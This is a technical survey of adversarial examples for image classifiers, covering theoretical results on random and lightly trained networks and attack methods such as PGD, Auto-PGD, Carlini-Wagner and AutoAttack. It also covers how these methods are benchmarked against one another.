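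*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) dropped the requirement that layers shrink and proved that one step is enough at any fixed depth, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. The paper also gives a simple geometric reason. For a ReLU network without constant terms, the output equals the dot product of the gradient and the input, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. When the input has many dimensions, d, a random gradient is almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The output is therefore far smaller than the product of the lengths, and a small step along the gradient is enough to reverse its sign.

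This proof's conditions are even further from practice. For two hidden layers, it assumes that the narrowest layer's width is at least the 480th power of a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the widest layer's width.

Some limit on depth is necessary, however. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, all of them very wide, gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. Each random ReLU layer brings different inputs closer together. If two inputs are at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between them after one wide layer is

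$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi}+\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta$$

The angle between two perpendicular inputs shrinks to 71 degrees after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. After enough layers, the network gives every input the same answer, so it has no adversarial inputs but is also useless. For inputs with d = 3,072 dimensions, d³ is about 29 billion layers, and the theorems do not establish how sensitivity declines at intermediate depths.

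The upper limit on width left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks were more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out by proving that one gradient step works at any width, provided the width and d both grow. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is almost linear throughout a neighbourhood of the input, but Montanari and Wu needed this only along the gradient, the direction in which the attacker moves.

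One gradient step is hard to analyze because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. But in a network with one hidden layer, the first-layer weights determine which units are active only through the weighted sums w_ℓ·x. Fixing those sums leaves the components of the weights perpendicular to x random and independent of the sums. Montanari and Wu use this fact to calculate how the outputs before and after the step vary together. Their result covers almost any continuous activation function, but the input has to be on the right scale. For example, if each unit stays at zero until its weighted sum exceeds 1, and the input is so small that no sum comes close, the gradient is zero and a small change to the input doesn't affect the output.

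### Convolutional networks: existence first, then a search

All these theorems concern fully connected networks, in which each unit has a separate weight for every value in the previous layer. Image classifiers more often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A convolutional layer therefore has far fewer independent random weights than connections, so proofs that rely on independent weights do not apply directly. Daniely and Schacham conjectured in 2020 that convolutional networks would behave like fully connected ones.

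Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that these networks have adversarial inputs, but did not show how to find them. The input is a list of vectors, one for each position, and each vector holds the d channels at that position (red, green and blue in a colour photograph). Applying the same rotation to every vector gives another input of the same length, and the random network treats the two inputs alike on average because its weights favour no direction. In many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that takes up a sizeable share of the space. So if the network answers "positive" on a sizeable share of the rotated inputs and "negative" on another sizeable share, the original input almost certainly has a neighbour with the opposite answer.

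This argument involves no gradient, so it gives an attacker no direction to try. Montanari and Wu had already pointed out that similar arguments about data spread evenly over a sphere explain why adversarial inputs are everywhere, but not why FGSM finds them so easily.

The existence proof covers some networks that the one-step theorems leave out. If the activation function is odd, meaning that ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), then negating the input negates the output, so the two answers are equally common among rotated inputs. Depth therefore cannot make the network give the same answer everywhere, as it does to a ReLU network. With an odd activation, only the first layer has to be random, and later layers can have any weights that do not depend on it. For ReLU networks, Daniely assumes a fixed depth and random weights in every layer. The guaranteed distance also depends on the number of channels, and for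 the three channels of a colour photograph it is greater than the length of the input itself.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) gives a way to find adversarial inputs when the activation function is smooth. One gradient step of constant length flips the answer with probability at least 95 percent. If most input values are not close to zero, the change has size about ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of input values across all positions. No search could find a change smaller by more than a constant factor, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of this order.

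The proof follows the same plan as the one for two layers. With high probability, the output is at most a, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, where a and C are constants. Along a step of that length, the output therefore falls at a rate of at least 2C/3, for a total of at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The new part is a bound on how far a random convolution can stretch its input. To prove it, Daniely and Mehalel split the input into frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so they can apply standard results about random matrices to many small problems instead of one large one.

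For a time, there was a proof that adversarial inputs exist for convolutional networks with smooth activations, but no proof that an attacker could find them efficiently. The newer theorem proves that an attacker can, provided the depth is fixed and the number of channels doesn't grow much from one layer to the next, whereas common image classifiers expand three colour channels to dozens in their first layer. For convolutional networks with ReLUs, Daniely and Mehalel only conjecture that one step is enough. Nobody has shown that the search is hard in that case, so the lack of a proof may not reflect any difficulty for an attacker.

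### Networks that stay close to their starting weights

Once training changes the weights, the random-network argument can fail. For example, training can turn the gradient towards the inputs the network has to recognise, so that the two are no longer almost perpendicular. A small early test showed no sign that this gave much protection. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with each image scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial input a few units away, the same order of magnitude as the theory gives for random weights.

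*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the one-step theorem to trained networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Theorists call this lazy training and study it because a network with one very wide hidden layer can learn a task while each unit's weights barely move. The theorem assumes that each of the m hidden units ends within C₀/√m of its starting weights, for some constant C₀. On an input of length 1, these movements can change the output by at most C₀ in total. The gradient has a length of order √d, and most of that length survives training, so one step of about 1/√d still flips the answer. The theorem covers every network that meets this condition, whatever training method produced it, so adversarial training does not help unless it moves the weights further.

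Like the theorems on random networks, this one has conditions that exclude networks of ordinary size. The width must be between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width qualifies until d, the number of input values, reaches about three million. Wang and colleagues tested much smaller networks on images of the digits 0 and 1, with 25 to 784 pixels and 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units. The smallest successful step still shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as the theorem predicts, and every network classified more than 99 percent of the unaltered test images correctly.

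They also ran adversarial training while forcing the weights to stay within a chosen distance of their starting values. With 784 pixels and changes of length 0.2, accuracy under PGD fell quickly to zero when this limit was below about 25/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. Just above that threshold, they could train networks that resisted PGD on every image. For 1,000 hidden units the threshold is about 0.8, while each unit's starting weights have a length of about 28. Moving the weights by less than 3 percent was therefore enough to leave the region where the attack always succeeds. The result shows how narrow this region around random weights can be, although the task was very easy and PGD may have missed some adversarial inputs.

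### Where training itself leads

Many settings of the weights classify the training data perfectly, and gradient descent favours some of them over others. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Because of it, ordinary training may favour networks with adversarial inputs even when robust networks are available.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens in one setting. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and are trained by gradient flow until the loss approaches zero, on nearly perpendicular examples of length √d. It is easy to build a robust network for such data by giving each example its own hidden unit, which responds only to that example. If the examples are almost exactly perpendicular, flipping one of this network's answers takes a change of nearly √d/4, or about 14 when d is 3,072.

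Gradient flow does not lead there. Earlier theorems show that the weights approach a solution, at least in a local sense, to the problem of giving every training example an output of at least 1 with the right sign while keeping the weights as small as possible. For a linear classifier, this is the same as putting the boundary as far from the examples as possible. With a hidden layer, the two aims can conflict. The conditions for a solution make each unit's weights a combination of training examples, and a change that contains a little of every example can affect all these contributions together. Vardi and colleagues prove that the vector

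$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$$

is such a change, where x_i is a training example, y_i is its label of +1 or −1, and η is a suitable positive number. Subtracting z from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the answer. If the two classes have similar numbers of examples, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/n), where n is the number of examples. With 3,072 inputs and 1,024 perpendicular examples, that is a constant times 1.7.

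Someone with the training data can compute this attack direction without a gradient or access to the network. The same direction works on every training example and on every network of this kind that gradient flow could produce from those data.

The theorem's main restriction is that the data must have fewer examples than input dimensions, or at least that only a limited number of examples can have an output of exactly 1 at the end of training. CIFAR-10 has many more training images than input dimensions, and photographs are far from perpendicular. But Vardi and colleagues found in experiments that the same small change still flipped almost all the labels when the training set was much larger than the input dimension. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for data in well-separated clusters, where gradient flow produces a network that does well on new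 data but is not robust, even though robust networks exist.

The outcome depends on the architecture as well as the data. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) proves that gradient flow can find robust networks on clustered data if a polynomial version of the ReLU replaces the usual one, according to the summary in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

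Even where the implicit bias favours robustness, ordinary gradient descent may be too slow to benefit from it. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with one input and two ReLUs, trained on one example at −1 and another at +1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the most robust position. The boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant set by the initial weights, while its denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps t. For almost every initial setting, the distance from 0 therefore shrinks as 1/ln(t). Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster, since this small one can arise as a part of them, but their proof covers only the two-unit case.

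## Searching in many steps

The one-step theorems apply to networks whose weights are random or have barely changed during training. In other networks, curvature can make a single long step unreliable. An attacker can instead take many short steps, recomputing the gradient before each one, as Kurakin and colleagues did. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) turned this approach into the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), and used it both to attack networks and to train them.

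### Projected gradient descent

For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, PGD needs a step size α and a number of steps T:

1. Add a random change of at most ε to every value of the original image x.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards to compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original setting, bring it back to the limit, and clip it to the legal range.
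5. Repeat from item 2 until T steps are complete, then check the network's answer.

In symbols, each step is

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(t)},y\big)\Big)$$

where Π is the projection in item 4. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε whenever it has grown longer. Every step costs one forward and one backward pass.

A margin that depends on two input changes, u and v, illustrates why the extra gradients help:

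$$m(u,v)=1-2u-0.5v+3uv,\qquad |u|\le 1,\quad |v|\le 1$$

The original image is at (0, 0), where the margin is 1. Both slopes are negative there, so FGSM raises u and v to their limits. At (1, 1) the product term adds 3 and the margin is 1.5, which is higher than at the start. A shorter step in the same direction fails too, because the margin never falls below 0.48 anywhere on that diagonal. PGD with steps of 0.25, here without the random start, takes a different route:

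| Point (u, v) | Margin | Slope in u | Slope in v | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | −2.00 | −0.50 | both up |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.56 | −1.25 | +0.25 | u up, v down |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.00 | −2.00 | +1.00 | u up, v down |
| (0.75, −0.25) | −0.94 | −2.75 | +1.75 | u up, v down |

The slope in v is −0.5 + 3u, so it becomes positive once u exceeds 1/6, and PGD then reverses the direction in which it moves v. After three steps, the network misclassifies the input. Three more steps lead to the corner (1, −1), where the margin is −3.5, the lowest in the square.

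*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) reports that three steps of 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, can be enough to cut the accuracy of leading undefended ImageNet networks to about 2 percent. Adversarially trained networks lose accuracy more slowly. Mądry and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD at 8/255. It classified 87.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1 percent after FGSM, 50.0 percent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent after twenty. One step therefore caused three quarters of the accuracy loss that twenty steps did, with about a twentieth of the computation.

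### The loss

PGD in its original form maximises cross-entropy, the loss used in training. This can make the search fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, the cat picture has scores of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for the other classes. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer on any image, but it lowers the probability of "dog" on this picture to about 10^−87, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

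Something similar happens in published defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was still 79.67 percent after a 100-step search with cross-entropy, but fell to 41.16 percent after searches with a loss built from differences between scores. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant alone made plain PGD far more effective.

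Cross-entropy also depends only on the probability of the correct class, while an attack's success depends on whether another class overtakes it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of one picture. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30 percent and the best wrong class 20 percent, so the attack fails, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 35 percent and a wrong class 57 percent, so the attack succeeds, but the loss is only 1.057. A search that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the failed version. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, they found 190 pictures on which PGD failed and a search using score differences succeeded. PGD's failed images had a higher average loss than the other search's successful ones. They put the frequency of such cases at 1.5 to 3 percent,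 which is small but larger than the gap between many competing defences.

The obvious alternative is to lower the margin itself. Papers often call this the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who popularised it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 only makes its gradient 100 times longer, and the sign step ignores length. Extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble, so Croce and Hein divide by another difference of scores:

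$$\text{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. For the cat picture, the value is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 0) = −1/3, whatever the scale of the scores. It becomes positive only when the network is wrong.

An attacker can also target each wrong class in turn and keep any input that fools the network. This often works better than an untargeted run, which may keep raising the score of a wrong class that never overtakes the correct one. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted ones on 36 networks for colour images, and accuracy was lower after the targeted runs on 35 of them. On one network, accuracy was 48.41 percent after the untargeted runs and 35.93 percent after the targeted ones. The four extra runs account for some of the gain, but probably not for a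 difference this large.

### The step size

Steps that are too long can trap the search. In the two-input example, steps of size 1 take the search from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both slopes have turned positive, then back to (0, 0), and it alternates between these two points forever. If the steps are too short, the search may not cross the permitted region in the time available. The best size differs from network to network, and an evaluator who picks a poor one will overestimate robustness.

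Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole region, and mixes a quarter of the previous movement into each new one. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores widely at first and refines later.

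The mixing alone lets Auto-PGD escape the trap above. With steps of 2, it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then (−0.25, −0.25), then (0.375, 0.375), and its fourth step reaches (1, −0.5), where the margin is −2.25.

Croce and Hein compared it with PGD on 43 networks, using each of the three losses. The table gives the average robust accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The PGD row shows the fixed-step version that most often did best, and that version also used momentum.

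| Search | Cross-entropy | Score difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step of ε/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Changing the loss lowers the average by four to six points, and changing the schedule lowers it by one or two. Some differences on single networks are much larger. The plain score difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR on one network and never more than 5 points better. Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD versions on most networks. It did worse mainly on networks with misleading gradients, where very long steps happened to work best.

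### Starting points and the number of steps

Gradient steps can also end at a point where no small move lowers the margin, although an adversarial input exists elsewhere. If the constant in the two-input margin is 2 instead of 1, the corner (1, −1) is still adversarial, with a margin of −2.5, but a search can now get stuck at (−1, 1), where the margin is 0.5 and every small permitted move raises it. With very small steps, a search gets stuck there if it starts where v exceeds u by more than 0.5, which covers 28 percent of the square. Five independent random starts would all fail about 0.2 percent of the time.

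Mądry and colleagues looked for such traps in real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained by their method. Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced accuracy on one of these networks, trained on CIFAR-10, to 44.04 percent, compared with a previously reported 47.04 percent. But similar losses do not guarantee similar margins, as the example from Liu and colleagues shows, so the experiment could not rule out that some endpoints were adversarial and others were not.

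Results for their digit classifier, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, show how quickly the returns diminish:

| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3 |

The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran fixed-step PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, and the loss usually levelled off early at a value below the one Auto-PGD reached. Enough steps and restarts can still make up for a simple method. The paper introducing one defence had reported 52.81 percent robust accuracy after 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. Croce and Hein's bundle of attacks reached 52.84 percent with a small fraction of that computation, and this was the only one of 49 networks for which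 it did not lower the published figure.

### The smallest change that works

PGD is a fixed-budget search. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. They minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t}z_j(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until class t has the highest score, and the constant c sets its weight. Suppose the score gap is 2 and falls by 3 for each unit of distance. The sum of the two terms is then smallest at a distance of 1.5c, unless the gap closes first, at a distance of 2/3. With c = 0.2 the search stops at 0.3 and fails, while any c above 0.44 takes it to the boundary. In a curved network, if c is much too large, the first steps raise the target class's score without keeping the change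 small, so the attack uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

To keep the pixels in their legal range, Carlini and Wagner write each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which can take any value. They found that clipping the pixels inside the objective could leave a search stuck on a flat spot. They also check the image after rounding its pixels to the discrete values an image can store, because rounding can undo a very small change. In one extreme case, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to change the classification by an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet.

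Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term on handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes. Two versions differed only in whether they used scores or probabilities. The one with scores succeeded every time, while the one with probabilities succeeded 44 percent of the time. Probabilities hardly change near the original image and then change steeply near the boundary, so no single c works for the whole path. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its adversarial images were on average 4.35 away from the originals, compared with 3.47 for the score difference.

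These comparisons took a lot of computation, with 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each. Many of the steps were a precaution, since the search usually came within 5 percent of its final result in the first 1,000. Plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value separately, all found equally good adversarial inputs, but Adam found them sooner. The finished attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent.

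The two forms of search are easy to convert into each other. A fixed-budget attack becomes a smallest-change attack if the program halves the budget after each success, doubles it after each failure and then narrows the interval. The budget can change how networks rank. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places as the budget changed.

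### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the bundle that Croce and Hein assembled so that evaluators would not have to tune anything. Its four members are:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, in nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, a smallest-change attack, also with nine targets and 100 steps for each. It treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat and moves towards it.
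- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 forward passes.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. FAB takes three passes per step, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also by Croce and Hein, so testing an image that resists all four takes about 9,700 passes. The attacks run in sequence, so weak networks take far fewer passes to test. Scionis and colleagues measured about 200 passes on networks that lost all their accuracy and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1 percent.

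Croce and Hein ran the bundle on 49 networks from recent papers without adapting it to any of them. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation for 48 networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 8. One network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero. Many of these overestimates therefore came from weak searches by the defences' designers, and a standard program could correct them in hours.

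The mixture matters because each attack in it fails badly on some network. Compared with the best of the four on the same network, cross-entropy Auto-PGD was up to 89 percentage points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59, while targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points worse. The 12-point gap was on a network with an unusual activation function, where FAB found no adversarial inputs. Accuracy on that network was 32.34 percent under targeted Auto-PGD, 20.44 percent under Square Attack and 18.50 percent under all four together, so the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

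### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but the older attacks may have had fewer passes or poor settings. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tests every attack on the same networks, with the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments in total, but their counts for CIFAR-10 (510) and ImageNet (140) add up to only 650.

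The program wraps each network in code that counts how often an attack uses it. Once the attack reaches its limit, the wrapper returns correct answers and zero gradients, which stops progress without crashing the attack. It also saves the best adversarial input found, because some implementations return only their last one.

The score for each attack uses its curve of robust accuracy against budget. A stronger attack pushes this curve down sooner and leaves less area under it. As a reference, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any attack found for each image, which gives the curve of an ideal combined attack. They then compute

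$$\text{optimality}=\frac{A_0-A}{A_0-A_*}$$

where A is the area under the attack's curve, A_* is the area under the reference curve, and A₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. Suppose that a network has 90 percent accuracy on unaltered images and the reference curve reaches zero at a budget of 10/255. In units of 1/255, A₀ is then 9. If A_* is 3 and A is 4, the attack scores 5/6, or about 83 percent. A score of 100 means that the attack matched the best known result on every image, which may not be the smallest change that exists.

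For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD had the highest average score, 97.6, followed by the untargeted version at 97.5. FGSM used only about 60 passes and scored 62.9, even though the benchmark let it try a series of budgets. Its score varied between networks, from 52 on one to 84 on another trained for certified robustness. None of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all the leading ones normalised the gradient so that its length did not determine the step size.

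### When the code is at fault

Some of the largest differences in AttackBench were between implementations of the same attack. On ImageNet, under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97 in the AdvLib library and 39.1 in its inventors' code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the inventors' code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions had similar scores on CIFAR-10, and Cinà and colleagues do not report an experiment that changed only the loss.

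A single setting can do as much harm. Another library, ART, restarts Auto-PGD five times by default, whereas the original runs it once. Because the total number of passes was fixed, the restarts used up passes that the search needed for trying smaller budgets. Under ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, the score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9 to about 26. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack use twice as many backward passes as they need, because they compute the gradients of two scores separately instead of taking the gradient of their difference.

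Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, most of which made an attack crash. Silent failures are more dangerous than crashes, because they make the network look robust. In their detailed results, the version of Auto-PGD in the library TorchAttacks made one forward pass and no backward pass on several CIFAR-10 networks, so it can't have searched for adversarial inputs. When they ran it on one image at a time instead of in batches, it scored 98.5, among the best.

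That broken version also shows a weakness in the benchmark. The broken version's published score on one network is 61.7, nearly the same as FGSM's 62.1, although by the formula an attack that changes nothing should score zero. The differences among the leading attacks agree with other evidence, but the low scores are less trustworthy. A simpler way to check an attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change the image. Any working attack should then succeed on every image, since it could turn the whole picture grey.

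### New objectives and combinations in 2026

Researchers have recently looked for better objectives and better ways to divide computation between attacks. Liu and colleagues' method, SDM (sequential difference maximisation), splits a gradient search into stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages lower the probability of the second most likely class, then the third and so on, which leaves more probability for the leading wrong class. Each stage starts from the result of the previous one.

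Liu and colleagues tested SDM on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and 500 steps per image. On a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, SDM made 58.79 percent of answers wrong, compared with 57.28 for Auto-PGD, 56.55 for PGD and 56.28 for Carlini and Wagner's method. On the same network with a different form of adversarial training, SDM reached 54.43 percent, Carlini and Wagner's method 53.70 and Auto-PGD 49.37. Carlini and Wagner's decade-old loss therefore provides most of SDM's advantage over Auto-PGD in that case. SDM's lead also disappears at large budgets, and Auto-PGD is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards. Liu and colleagues describe SDM's results as comparable to those of the full AutoAttack, and report that combining the two gives stronger results.

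Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a given number of passes among existing methods. On 17 networks, they recorded how the smallest change found by each attack shrank as the attack ran. They then built a combination greedily, at each stage giving more passes to whichever attack, restart or target class improved the average optimality score most per pass. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image and tested the resulting combinations on 13 other networks. One of the ingredients was a new form of Auto-PGD that lowers the limit on the size of the change after each success and raises it after each failure, so it finds the smallest change in a single run.

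Under ℓ2, the 12,000-pass combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the usual budgets and reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more. Under ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 networks at those budgets and was 0.2 points weaker on average, although it beat AutoAttack on 10 when compared over whole curves.

The ℓ∞ combination uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes on random restarts, which suggests that once a few good attacks have finished, new starting points help more than longer runs. But there is little left to gain from either, since tripling the passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average ℓ∞ score only from 99.29 to 99.57. The reference for that score comes from the same pool of attacks, all of which follow gradients, so the score is weak evidence about networks with misleading gradients. On those networks, a gradient-free search, such as AutoAttack's fourth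 member, may still find adversarial inputs that the whole pool missed.

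## How a trained network's smoothness changes the search

The number of steps a gradient search needs depends partly on how smooth the network is, and researchers use "smooth" to mean either a small slope or low curvature. A small slope leaves fewer adversarial inputs within a given perturbation size, while low curvature makes the remaining ones easier to find.

### What slope and curvature guarantee

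Suppose that an image has margin m and that the gradient of the margin has ℓ2 length g. Let β be an upper bound on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. The attacker takes one step of length r straight against the gradient. At first the margin falls at a rate of g, and after a distance t it still falls at a rate of at least g − βt. Adding up these rates along the step gives the guaranteed fall:

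$$\int_0^r (g-\beta t)\,dt \;=\; gr-\frac{\beta r^2}{2}$$

Once this reaches m, the step is certain to bring the margin down to zero. The same reasoning also limits every attacker. In no direction can the margin fall faster than g + βt, so a change of length r lowers it by at most gr + βr²/2. If that is less than m, there is no adversarial input within r. For an image with a margin of 1, the two bounds give:

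| Slope g | Curvature bound β | No adversarial input closer than | One step certain to succeed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 | no guarantee |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.72 | 4.38 |

When curvature is low, the nearest adversarial input lies within a narrow range of distances, and one step reaches it. As β rises, the range widens at both ends. The guaranteed fall in the margin is greatest for a step of length r = g/β, where it equals g²/(2β). If the slope g and the margin are both 1, one step is no longer guaranteed to succeed once β exceeds 0.5. It may still work, because the bound is for the worst possible change in the gradient.

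The network in the last row is both robust and easy to search. Its adversarial inputs are about four times as far away as those in the first row, but a single step still finds one that is almost as close as possible.

An attacker facing high curvature can take short steps and recompute the gradient after each. If the gradient's length is at least g throughout the search, a step of length g/β lowers the margin by at least g²/(2β), so closing a margin of m takes at most about 2βm/g² steps. With m and g equal to 1, that is 4 steps for β = 2 and 20 for β = 10, and the total distance travelled is at most 2 in both cases. Higher curvature therefore requires more passes through the network but not necessarily a larger change to the image.

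Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 multiplies both g and β by 10 without changing any answer, so neither means much alone. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore uses normalised curvature, the norm of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) divided by the length of the gradient. A linear network would change its answer at a distance of m/g, and one step is certain to succeed if the normalised curvature times this distance is at most one half. The theorems on random networks rely on a similar condition.

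### Adversarial training makes networks straighter

Training on adversarial inputs lowers the curvature as well as making the network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial inputs from DeepFool, a multi-step attack that they had developed earlier. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly under attack at 4/255:

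| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After | 61.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

Before the extra training, an attacker who took one step instead of twenty missed adversarial inputs for almost 38 percent of the images. Afterwards, the difference between the two attacks was about 4 percent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the result somewhat paradoxical because the network had become more robust and yet "easier to fool", in the sense that simple attacks worked about as well as complex ones.

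The smoothness makes the search easier only relative to the best attack. FGSM caused errors on 39 percent of the images after the extra training, down from 62 percent before. A full evaluation of a robust network also takes longer, as the pass counts for AutoAttack showed, because the search runs to the end on every image for which it finds no adversarial input.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by estimating the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian for 100 test images. They compared gradients at points a small but finite distance apart, because the gradient of a ReLU network's scores changes only in jumps. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large in the original network, and the extra training reduced them sharply.

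They also proved that, if the loss is quadratic near the image, a larger top eigenvalue brings the nearest adversarial input closer, other things being equal. Curvature can help or hinder the search, depending on which way the loss bends. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 for the attack to succeed, and its slope starts at 1. If the slope grows by 2 per unit of distance, the attacker succeeds after a distance of 0.62. If it shrinks by 2 per unit, the loss rises by only 0.25 before it starts to fall. The bound β covers both cases, so a high β permits nearer adversarial inputs and also makes a gradient step less reliable.

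After the adversarial training, the gradient was also more closely aligned with the direction in which the loss bends upwards most. The cosine between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. On the more robust network, a step along the gradient was therefore close to the step that gained most from curvature.

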